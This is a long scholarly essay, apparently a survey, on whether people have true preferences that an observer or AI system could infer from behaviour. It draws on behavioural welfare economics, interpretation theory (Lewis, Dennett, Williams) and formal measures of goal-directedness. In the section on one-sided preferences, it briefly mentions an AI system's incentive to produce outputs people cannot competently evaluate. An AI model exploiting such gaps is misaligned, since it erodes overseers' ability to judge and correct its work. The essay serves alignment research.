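Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do. He thinks we can conclude that Joe prefers fruit without supposing that an inner agent has weighed the options.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond by adding to the story that Joe also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would have regretted missing it if he had reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit. Counting only the regret at the mirror assumes that Joe reasons correctly there and badly in the cafeteria, which is what Hausman needed to show.

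This is a good reply if Joe's regrets go both ways, but some people never regret having eaten the fruit. Hausman's evidence would count for more in their case, although treating regret as a sign of what somebody values would still require an assumption.

A later defence drops the inner agent and relies on *structural rationality*, which means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever caused them. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. He is incoherent if he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires eating fruit, and intends to eat cake.

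Joe could become coherent with a single change, by giving up either the cake or the intention to stay healthy. A defender can break this tie with the general knowledge that health is usually good for people. This gives a definite answer, but one that no longer comes only from Joe.

Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that this kind of gap is common. For example, a person might be choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside, at the same rent. If they pick one today and the other tomorrow, they may have no settled view about how much extra space would justify a longer commute. Even if rationality requires them to settle on a consistent preference, it doesn't determine which one.

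The fallacy, in Thoma's view, is to assume that because people ought to have precise preferences, there is already a precise fact about their welfare. Analysts who fill in the missing precision may be using their own values. Thoma suspects that economists have done this when they assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, or when they correct people's attitudes to risk towards neutrality. Thoma recommends either using a method like P*, which leaves such cases open, or admitting that the standard is no longer purely the person's own.

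Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the view that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences and answers objections to it, including the one about inner rational agents.

### An impossibility result

Economists would like a method that keeps two principles, but the savings example shows why none can. The first, *consumer sovereignty*, is that people's choices show what is better for them by their own standards. The second, *normative context-independence*, is that those standards stay the same in every context. Together they imply that the worker will choose the same savings rate under both defaults, but the worker chooses different rates.

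*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts approaches by which of these two principles they use to get from behaviour to welfare. Purification requires normative context-independence. The paper argues that this principle has limited justification when people's behaviour depends on context, and concludes that a general method for finding true preferences "might be impossible". This leaves open whether true preferences exist, and someone with independent evidence of a stable preference could still use it in a particular case.

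Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, ask economists to state which values they rely on. They show that defining welfare in advance can violate *normative individualism*, roughly the principle that a person's own standards determine what is good for them. An economist who simply declares that saving more is better for the worker risks violating it. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think this principle is the most important one to keep. They propose weakening consumer sovereignty to what they call consumer autonomy, which is meant to respect people's own standards while allowing for errors.

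### Which economists accept the thesis?

Economists who purify preferences reject the thesis that values are relative to a model. They believe the worker has an underlying preference between 3% and 10%, which a good enough model of the worker's mistakes would reveal. Salant and Rubinstein's model also combines an underlying preference with a model of mistakes. Defenders of structural rationality reject the thesis when there is a single closest way to make a person coherent. When several ways are equally close, they need a further premise to choose among them.

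Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", so they don't ask what objectives lie behind them. But their rankings depend on what an analyst treats as an ancillary condition and which situations the analyst includes, and they accept that different analysts may decide these differently.

Someone who holds the thesis can therefore use P* but interpret it differently. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person chooses consistently within each frame, and every frame can occur with every menu, P* ranks x above y exactly when the person prefers x to y in every frame. If we treat the preferences in each frame as a separate model of the worker, P* contains only the rankings on which all the models agree. Someone who is cautious about acting where models disagree likewise relies on their agreement.

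Thoma accepts part of the thesis, that there may be no fact about which flat is better for someone and that anyone who ranks them anyway has added something. But Thoma takes the person's underlying desires for space and a short commute to be real, which limits the indeterminacy. Steiner goes further and holds that even attributing those desires depends on a model. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring welfare from choices requires a normative premise. That claim is compatible with the thesis but doesn't establish it.

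Infante and colleagues come closest to defining values relative to a chosen model. They don't object to what they call *regularisation*, which means adjusting a person's inconsistent preferences to fit a model someone needs to use. They compare it to researchers assigning every job seeker one home address in a study of unemployment. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the researchers have to make somewhat arbitrary decisions, but they don't claim to have discovered where anyone truly lives. Similarly, a doctor might construct consistent preferences for an unconscious patient, relative to the doctor's model, without claiming that the patient already had them. But Infante and colleagues insist that nobody should present the result as a correction of the patient's errors, whereas an observer who adopts the override model does say that the addict's craving leads to mistakes.

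Robert Sugden, one of the three, has proposed that economists stop using preference satisfaction as the standard. His *opportunity criterion* values people's opportunities to choose, without referring to preferences behind their choices. He suggests that people who know their choices vary with context might still want public officials to respect those choices. He therefore agrees with the thesis that there may be no consistent preferences to find, but rejects the idea that someone should pick a model and construct them.

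On Sugden's approach, the employer would offer all three savings rates, make it easy to switch, and not claim that either default corrects a mistake. This approach is attractive when people can choose for themselves. It is less helpful to the doctor, who can't hand the decision back to the unconscious patient, or to an AI system that has to act before its user has considered the options.

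## Is there a fact about what a person wants that models only approximate?

An economist who looks for the worker's true preference between two savings rates assumes that the worker has one. Whether people have such preferences is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers of interpretation disagree about whether all the physical facts about a person would determine what that person wants. Some think these facts determine exactly one set of wants, others think they leave several equally correct sets, and a few think there are no wants at all.

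### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Suppose no trace remains of how much heroin the addict injected last Tuesday, and two friends guess different amounts. There will never be evidence to settle their disagreement, but at most one of them is right.

Now suppose the friends know the dose and every other physical fact about the addict, but still disagree about whether the addict wanted it. They may have overlooked something those facts imply, or there may be no right answer.

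Philosophers say that the evidence *underdetermines* the dose, meaning that there is a fact about the dose but the evidence doesn't reveal it. If nothing makes either friend right about what the addict wanted, then the want is *indeterminate*. In both cases, two incompatible accounts fit all the evidence, so finding two such accounts doesn't tell us which case we are in.

This limits what Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem can show. Every reward function may fit a person's behaviour, but behaviour is only part of the physical facts, and something else might make one reward function the right one.

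### Rabbits and thermometers

The modern argument for indeterminacy began with language. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language only by watching its speakers. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist can translate this as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and can adjust the translations of other words so that whole sentences fit the speakers' behaviour equally well either way. Quine concluded that no expression has a uniquely correct translation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

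Quine thought that if two translations both fit all the physical facts, there is no fact about which is correct. He usually held that physics is different. Two physical theories might fit every possible observation, and there would still be a fact about which was true.

On Quine's view, a translation is correct if it fits the speaker's behaviour, and several translations do. But in the rabbit example, the choice between them doesn't matter to someone trying to help the speaker, because anyone who receives a rabbit also receives its undetached parts. The three models of the addict imply different actions, so Steiner needs a stronger kind of indeterminacy than the rabbit example illustrates.

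Quine's student Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings without knowing either at the start. Part of his answer was a principle of *charity*. In a line that David Lewis quotes in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Davidson looks for a theory that makes the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the interpreter's own standards.

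The principle of charity still leaves more than one acceptable interpretation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes indeterminacy as the claim that there can never be a single correct one. Davidson thought this was harmless because the speaker has one set of attitudes, which interpreters can record in several ways. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) quotes his comparison with temperature, in which the air can be 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction.

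The comparison doesn't work for the addict, because the override and pressure models disagree about whether the addict prefers using heroin or abstaining, whereas the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales never disagree about which of two rooms is warmer. Davidson could reply that charity excludes one of the models, but which one it excludes depends on the interpreter's own values. An interpreter who thinks heroin ruins lives will find the override model more charitable, while one who thinks heroin is worth the harm it does will find the pressure model more charitable.

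### What does Karl want?

Lewis states the problem in its most general form. He imagines knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what each of his particles is doing, his whole history and what would have happened in other circumstances. The task is to work out from this what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to propose a research method.

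Lewis proposes six principles, most of which concern language. Two matter most for desires. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him. Lewis's version of charity is that we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, roughly what we would have believed and desired in his place. Lewis answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold.

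Lewis takes these principles from common sense and thinks they more or less define what beliefs and desires are. If he is right, an observer who relies on them is not adding an optional assumption to the facts. In the anti-greedy explanation, the bar customer always orders the drink they want less. Lewis could say that this is not a rival account of the customer's desires, because a state that always leads someone away from a thing isn't a desire for that thing.

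The three models of the addict are harder to separate. The table shows how the two principles apply to each model if the interpreter thinks heroin is bad and the addict's beliefs about the drug are accurate.

| Model | Do the desires give good reasons for what the addict does? | Are they what the interpreter thinks the addict ought to desire? |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Only when calm | Yes |
| Pressure | Only during a craving | No |
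| Switch | Always | Only when calm |

The pressure model does worse than the switch model on both principles, so this interpreter can discard it. (An interpreter who approved of heroin would discard the override model instead.) The override model does best on charity and the switch model does best on rationalization, and Lewis gives no rule for weighing the two. He allows for the effects of a person's past, such as a learned taste for raw eel. If the interpreter thinks that anyone with the addict's history would want heroin during a craving, the switch model also does better on charity.

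Lewis suspects that his list of principles is incomplete. One of them is that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what Karl is disposed to say. Lewis thinks there should be a similar principle for desires but doesn't see how to state it. Such a principle could help here, because the addict tells friends about wanting to quit.

Lewis accepts that some cases have no single right answer, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. In these cases, no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, and different compromises among the principles give different results. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit every principle perfectly and yet assign Karl different desires. If somebody proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles.

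He calls this a credo, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. It also does not help with the addict, because neither of the remaining models fits perfectly. So although he is unusually confident that the facts determine what people want, he makes an exception for people much like the addict.

*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) adds that when the best interpretations conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate only to the extent of the conflict. We can credit Karl with only the attitudes that all of these interpretations assign or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns. The override and switch models agree that the addict wants to abstain when calm. On the more daring option, the addict both wants heroin and wants to abstain during a craving, which is a reasonable thing to say about an addict.

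### Two good interpretations of Ella

Daniel Dennett allows more indeterminacy than Lewis. He uses the term *intentional stance* for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists have good reason to use even though nobody could find one by cutting an object open.

Dennett uses a picture of 900 dots to explain what makes such things real. In each of its ten rows, ten black dots alternate with ten white dots, forming five black bars. He then adds random specks. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions may take fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if any description of the picture that uses it is shorter than the full list of dots.

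Two observers may find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while the other uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can profit by betting on what comes next.

Dennett then imagines Brown and Jones, who agree about most of Ella's beliefs and desires. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to die by suicide, and Jones disagrees. If Brown turns out to be right, Jones treats the failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. In the long run, they may predict equally well, with no pattern in their errors that either could use to improve. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then show which of them had described Ella's real beliefs, and that an observer would have to choose between their interpretations on practical grounds.

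Dennett still thinks interpretations can be plainly wrong. Someone might insist that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. Defending that story would require more and more inventions. So in his view several interpretations can be correct, provided each is compact, makes reliable predictions and presents the person as reasonably coherent.

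Ella's interpreters make different predictions, whereas the three models of the addict make the same ones. A footnote in Dennett describes a case closer to the addict's, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different programs, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Nearly the same question arises for Armstrong's machine H, whose behaviour fits three accounts of what it wants.

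These examples show that radical indeterminacy is possible, but not that it is common in humans. Dennett also limits his conclusion to cases where no cleaner pattern inside the head explains the noisy pattern outside it.

### Desires as states inside the head

Jerry Fodor believed there is a cleaner pattern. According to Dennett, Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, like sentences in an inner language, and that behaviour looks untidy because errors obscure an orderly process. Dennett's bars were made this way by a program that drew perfect bars and then added specks, so anyone who reads the program can tell which dots are noise. If desires are like this, a person has one correct set of them. A state counts as a desire for heroin because of its content and its causal role (what produces it and what it leads the person to do).

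Dennett replies that a different process can produce similar bars. He starts with dots that are denser in some places than in others, then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots and gives all three the colour that most of them already have. Fairly sharp edges appear, although no hidden program drew them. Dennett thinks language may make mental states more definite in the same way, because a person has to say "I want it" or "I don't" even if the state behind the words is less definite.

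Paul Churchland, who shares this suspicion of language, goes further and expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. On his view, no description of a person's desires is correct, because desires don't exist. Dennett thinks the evidence doesn't yet support either Fodor's position or Churchland's.

Lewis also thinks desires are inner states, but he denies that their role in one individual settles what they are. His example in the postscripts is the Texas Instruments 58C calculator. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does. A defective 58C can be in the same state, but with different effects. Lewis says the defective one also has that number in register 17, because that is what the state is in calculators of that kind.

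By the same reasoning, the state behind an addict's craving could be a desire for heroin because similar states work as desires in most people, even if it works oddly in the addict. But the result may depend on whether we compare the addict with all humans or only with other addicts. Lewis accepts that there may be no right comparison group, which adds another source of indeterminacy.

A complete list of an addict's inner states might include both a desire for heroin and a desire to quit. We could use the list to show that the addict has both desires, but an assistant would still need to know which one to serve.

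### The interpretation that makes a person most rational

J. Robert G. Williams has developed Lewis's approach in more detail. In an interview, *The Nature of Representation* (2015), he describes the problem that has interested him since graduate school. If people's beliefs and desires are whatever would make their actions rational given their evidence, then crazy interpretations seem to meet this condition as easily as sensible ones. For example, we could say that the addict pours heroin away to please the drains and books places at the clinic out of love for its chairs.

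According to Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, the core of Williams's theory is that the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises their dispositions to act, given what they perceive. *The Metaphysics of Representation* (Williams 2021) begins with simpler cases. A metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because its function is to bend in response to it. Williams gives a similar account of perception and of the intentions that control movement.

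Functions alone do not explain desires so easily. Williams gives the example of Harry, who wants world peace and doesn't get it, though nothing in him has malfunctioned. Williams therefore supplements the physical facts with normative facts about which beliefs the evidence would justify and which actions a person's beliefs and desires would justify. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational by these standards.

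*Reply to Critics* (Williams, 2021) uses this theory to exclude several strange interpretations. Some assign bizarre properties to ordinary concepts in such a way that the oddities cancel out in whole thoughts. Williams excludes these because such unnatural properties can't feature in good explanations, so a person who reasoned with them would be less responsive to evidence. This naturalness constraint does little to separate the three models of the addict, because they all use ordinary ideas like heroin and abstinence.

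Other strange interpretations agree with the ordinary one within a "bubble" around the person and differ only outside it. The bubble can include everything the person could ever perceive or affect. On such an interpretation, Harry might want peace on Earth but something else in distant galaxies. Williams argues that consistency among a person's attitudes isn't enough to rule out these interpretations, but that a fuller standard of rationality is. That would matter to anyone trying to extend a person's preferences to situations the person has never faced.

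Williams also denies that behaviour alone determines beliefs and desires. He considers a creature that acts exactly like a person called Sally but finds every response in a gigantic lookup table. He holds that it does not share Sally's beliefs and desires, because its inner states are not organised like hers. The indifferent explanation of the bar customer, in which the planner returns fixed actions whatever the rewards, describes the customer as something like this creature. Facts about how the customer works inside could therefore count against this explanation, even though it predicts every order.

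Williams's formula implies that a person has one correct set of desires whenever a single interpretation makes them most rational. He agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that physical facts don't settle what a person wants without normative assumptions, but he thinks the correct assumptions are themselves facts. On this view, people who disagree about whether the addict really wants heroin may not know some fact about rationality.

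It is less clear what that truth would be. If rationality only requires actions to make sense given the person's desires, the switch model does best, because in it the addict has good reasons throughout. If rationality also requires people to want what they have most reason to want, the override model may do best. Anyone who doubts that any standard of rationality is the right one will see Williams's supplement as another choice of model.

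### From difficult choices to no true values

Steiner argues in the introductory essay that humans have no true values, because anyone inferring preferences has to make five choices, no way of making them is uniquely privileged, and different choices can give very different results.

One commenter under that essay objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. The commenter took Steiner to be discussing models with blanks for a person's beliefs and desires. Such models have no true values in the sense that no way of filling in the blanks describes a human being perfectly, but the commenter found this claim uncontroversial and boring. A more interesting claim would be that no way of filling them in predicts the person well enough. The commenter argued that Steiner's list of choices doesn't establish this, because it shows only that good values for the blanks are hard to find or define, not that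 none exist.

Steiner replied that the argument was mainly against a naive picture in which people have a utility function and we judge an AI system by comparing its results with that function. For Steiner, the big question was how to talk about misalignment without assuming a unique standard. The commenter thought Steiner was still calling the picture wrong while arguing only that it was too hard to use. Steiner agreed that the claim needed to be clearer.

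The commenter is right that indeterminacy doesn't follow from unavoidable choices alone. Steiner also needs the premise that nothing about the person makes one set of choices correct. Lewis's thief and Dennett's ambiguous machine make that premise plausible in particular cases, but not for everything a person wants.

However, the commenter's test is too weak to establish true values. Several ways of filling in the blanks could each predict a person well enough but imply different wants, as the models of the addict do. Good parameters would then exist, but there would be too many of them to serve as a single standard.

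Another commenter had no problem with preferences varying by environment. The same person might prefer apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one. A system could learn a coherent set of preferences for each environment, along with the person's preferences about which environment to be in. Steiner answered that people aren't coherent even within a single environment. Building someone's values out of smaller sets only helps if people act like rational maximisers at some level. Otherwise, even the smallest sets have the original problem.

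Elsewhere in the discussion, Steiner accepted that we have values in the plain sense, and denied only that we have a single utility function from which any deviation is bad. That position is much easier to defend than the claim that there are no facts about what people want. Even Fodor could accept it, since a person can have many definite desires in their head without having one function that ranks every outcome.

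### Conflicting preferences without models

Steve Byrnes, who works on the mechanisms behind human motivation, suggested in a comment on the fourth essay that Steiner could make nearly every point without the word "model". In Byrnes's description, people have lots of preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, for example, saving several people from a runaway trolley means causing another person's death, so his preference for saving lives conflicts with his preference against killing. He found this description more natural than saying that different models fit one person's preferences.

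Steiner was happy with the rephrasing but wanted to keep talking about models, because people with very different theories all talk about preferences. Steiner also resisted the idea that each preference belongs to something like a smaller agent inside the person. Even a thermostat can be described in several ways without containing several agents. Steiner expects a person to have something like 10,000 mostly overlapping models, whereas people who talk about inner agents usually imagine a couple of dozen distinct ones. The two preferences in the trolley problem also don't bargain as agents might, by agreeing to push the lever one way for a while and then the other.

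Byrnes thought this missed the point. Steiner was asking how an AI system would model what a human wants, while Byrnes was asking what produces human motivation. The two discussions had a parallel structure, but Steiner still didn't think the parallel with inner agents was very deep.

If preferences are real parts of the mechanism, the addict may have both a desire for heroin and a desire to quit, and an observer who reports only one has missed a fact. The conflict between them would explain why no single utility function describes the addict, even though there is a definite fact about which desires the addict has. Someone could still defend a version of the override model by admitting that the desire for heroin is real but arguing that it shouldn't count. An assistant would still have to weigh the two desires, and unless something about the addict fixes the right weights, somebody else has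 to choose them.

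## Does predictive success make one model of a person the right one?

An observer who can't find the correct weights inside a person could keep whichever model predicts the person best for its size. Steiner applies this test to individual preferences, and other researchers have devised formal measures of how well a goal explains what a system does. In each case, somebody still has to choose what to predict and which models to compare.

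### Competent preferences

Steiner calls a preference *competent* if treating someone as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting what they do across many contexts. For example, a preference for two bananas over one is competent if the person takes two in the morning, at night, and even after reading a pamphlet against bananas. It is incompetent if their choice changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they hear the arguments for and against, even if they say they prefer two.

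A preference can be competent even if it has never been satisfied. Someone who has only ever had one banana at a time may still competently prefer two, as long as that preference helps explain how they have reacted to getting only one.

A competent preference can also cover only a small part of a person's behaviour. Steiner compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law isn't fundamental or universal, but it works within its domain of validity. Similarly, an observer can say that someone prefers two bananas without modelling the rest of their life. Steiner thinks we have many such laws about people but no single theory that explains everything about them.

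### Keeping score in bits

Steiner suggests scoring a model by its bits of predictive usefulness over some period, minus the bits it takes to write the model down. A model gains one bit each time it assigns the actual outcome twice the probability that blind guessing would.

If someone picks two bananas over one 95% of the time, a model that predicts this gains about 0.71 bits per choice over a coin toss, or 71 bits over 100 choices. If the model takes 20 bits to write down, its net score is 51 bits. If the person picks two bananas only 55% of the time, the best such model gains less than one bit over 100 choices and its net score is about −19 bits, so the observer would do better to leave bananas out of the model.

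We can compare larger models in the same way. The table uses invented figures to score three models of an imaginary office worker who buys a pastry most mornings, often talks about eating less sugar, and sometimes crosses the street to avoid the bakery.

| Model | What the worker wants | Bits gained per day | Bits to write down | Score over 30 days | Score over 100 days | Score over 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
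| Taste | Pastries | 2 | 20 | **40** | 180 | 780 |
| Temptation | To avoid sugar | 3 | 60 | 30 | **240** | 1,140 |
| Changing wants | Pastries on stressful days only | 3.5 | 200 | −95 | 150 | **1,200** |

In the best model over 30 days, the worker wants pastries, but in the best model over 100 days, the worker wants to avoid sugar. In the best model over 400 days, what the worker wants depends on stress. The worker's habits are the same in all three cases, and only the period that the observer wants to predict differs.

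Predicting more people can have the same effect. Over ten days, the taste model scores 0 for this worker and the temptation model scores −30. If the observer also has to predict nine colleagues with the same habits, and can use one description for all ten people, there are 100 days of behaviour to predict, and the temptation model wins with 240. Whether the first worker wants pastries then depends on whether the observer also predicts the colleagues.

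Someone who believes in true values could reply that 30 days is too little evidence, and that we should trust the model that predicts best in the long run. This is reasonable when the models make different predictions, because the length of a model's description matters less as data accumulate. But the three models of the addict make the same predictions, so only their length can distinguish them, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that length is an unreliable guide. Judging models by long-run prediction also favours those that contain no preferences at all.

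### Why the search needs limits

With enough data and computing power, the best predictor of the worker might be a detailed simulation of their body, in which nothing corresponds to a want. Steiner accepts that nobody with infinite computing power would model people as pursuing goals. Goals are useful to observers with limited resources, who need compact patterns of the kind Dennett counts as real.

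An observer who wants to learn about preferences therefore has to consider only *agent-shaped* models, in which something plays the role of preferences. These models also need human limits on which actions count as available, and Steiner leaves these limits to common sense for now.

Common sense may not be enough to choose between models of the office worker. Buying a pastry is good evidence of wanting one if the worker could easily have walked past the bakery, but hardly evidence at all if the craving made that impossible. Before scoring the models, the observer has to decide how free the worker was to walk past, and that decision may determine whether the taste model or the temptation model scores better. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner concludes that choosing a model should look like learning how people want to be modelled, rather than deriving a model from principles that take no account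 of people.

Steiner also warns that competence is not the same as importance. The worker might trade tea for coffee with perfect consistency but be confused about whether to have children. An assistant that ranked preferences by competence would then protect the preference about drinks first. Steiner doubts that an important preference could be useless for predicting someone's behavior. That seems right for everyday wants, but less so for wishes people rarely get to act on, such as what should happen after their death.

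### When the evidence is one-sided

Competent preferences can conflict. Steiner gives the example of wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim, both of which help to predict the same person. Whatever an assistant does, the outcome will violate some competent preferences.

Steiner therefore singles out *one-sided competent preferences*, for which the predictive evidence overwhelmingly favors one side. For example, we can predict the dolphin trainers' behavior much better by supposing they wanted a clean pool than by supposing they wanted one full of small pieces of rubbish.

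These preferences are the best case for choosing a model by how well it predicts. The taste model's lead over 30 days is only 10 bits, so a small change in the period can reverse it. A lead of thousands of bits would remain after most changes to the period, the population or the language the observer writes the models in.

But even when one model predicts far better than the others, its lead depends on which models are compared. A model in which the trainers want a dirty pool and always act against their own wants fits their behavior equally well, just as the anti-greedy explanation fits the bar customer's. The observer still needs a normative assumption to exclude the dirty-pool model.

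One-sided preferences also fail to cover some cases that seem bad. In Steiner's example, an AI system has an incentive to produce outputs that people aren't competent to evaluate, and people have no competent preference against these outputs.

### Agents and devices

A related problem is measuring whether a system has goals at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device responds to its inputs by a rule, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. They start with a probability of one half for each and update it by Bayes' rule as the system moves.

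One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to get there instead of the 36 it needed.

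In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent if the models allowed goals to change along the way. Otherwise, the device explanation fitted better. An observer faces the same choice when deciding whether to consider the switch model of the addict.

The result also depends on the list of possible goals. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so a triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, though one might say it wanted to avoid them. The observer could instead consider every goal and device that a computer program can describe, giving shorter programs more weight, but would then have to choose a programming language. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective because they reflect the observer's biases and background knowledge.

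### A score for each goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse goes towards some cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese scores 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. (The units are natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit.)

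A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance.

The score also depends on which variables the goal can refer to. If they include the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because the goal could be to do exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about other variables, such as where the system ends up.

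One experiment shows that an agent's true goal is not always the one that best predicts its behavior. Researchers calculated the best policies for an artificial agent that earned a reward for reaching any of several squares, and the agent headed for the nearest ones. As they enlarged the target region, the true goal's predictive score fell, but a narrower goal that rewarded only the nearest squares continued to score highly. An observer who chose the highest-scoring goal would have missed that the other squares were equally rewarding to the agent.

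### Changing what actions do

An experimenter could discover the wider goal by blocking the nearest squares. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of adaptation, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

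In one example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, and 25% of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn this, it will go left. If they leave the cheese alone but make the mouse slip 75% of the time, it will aim left to slide right.

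They can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm uses such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as goals. The labels depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the goal.

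The proof that the algorithm gives the right labels assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which excludes biases. An addict whose dealer moved away might look for a new one during a craving, and the same addict, when calm, might look for a new clinic if the old one closed. These experiments would show that both heroin and abstinence guide what the addict does, but not which one an assistant should serve.

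### Goals that are simple but hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that favours goals much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve them. Roughly, a policy pursues a goal with intelligence g if every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the goal and the accompanying beliefs combined. Complexity can include computing time as well as length of description. Winning at Go is a good candidate because it is easy to state but hard to achieve.

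This measure excludes the greedy explanation of the bar customer, because the goal in that explanation contains the whole policy and is therefore at least as complex as the policy. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in this sense, and presented this as contrary to Armstrong's thesis. Kosoy later thought that the formal statement was false but that another version might work. Applying the measure to people would also require assuming that they are good at pursuing their goals, but the addict in the override model is bad at avoiding heroin.

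*PreDCA*, an explanation of Kosoy's plan for aligning an AI system, gives a formula for the probability that an agent has a particular utility function U:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. If U takes 20 bits to describe and only one random policy in 2^50 does as well as the agent, the formula gives U a weight of 2^−20 / 2^−50 = 2^30. A goal therefore gets more weight the simpler it is and the harder it is to achieve by accident.

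The formula doesn't specify how to draw the random policies. One commenter considered making every sequence of actions equally likely. The goal of acting exactly like this person would then eventually beat every other goal, because describing the person's brain takes a fixed number of bits, whereas the chance of matching their behaviour at random shrinks with every further action. Another commenter replied that giving more weight to simpler policies solves this problem.

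Another objection involves two versions of happiness. One is certain chemical states in the brain. The other is what people would value if they were much smarter, and it excludes putting everyone's brain in a vat. An ordinary person's behaviour might promote both about equally well, in which case the formula would favour the chemical version because it is simpler to describe.

### Can a score be objective?

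Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measure of agency needs prior choices. One is where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Another is what counts as a meaningful goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal. They suggest predictive power might be a principle for making these choices, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible.

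Goals can also be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it in under an hour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such distinctions are very hard to draw in general, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of an objective feature of the system. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Some objectivity also remains, because once an observer has fixed the candidate models, the period and the language, there is a fact about which model scores highest.

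### Would different learners find the same values?

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide variety of minds and machines will converge on the same concepts. If it is true, perhaps every good learner would settle on the same concept of what a person values, whatever choices its designers made. The best argument for the hypothesis is a theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), which shows that if two learners make the same predictions, certain conditions guarantee that one learner's concepts can be translated into the other's. But the theorem does not show that human values meet those conditions. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises the main doubt about the hypothesis, which is that learners may agree mostly because they are similar to one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) supports this doubt with its finding that untrained language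 models had more similar internal representations (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained ones (0.612). A commenter under *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* also pointed out that even if learners do converge, the concept they find may not be the values we would want an AI system to optimise.

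## Can knowledge of the brain settle which parts of a person are values?

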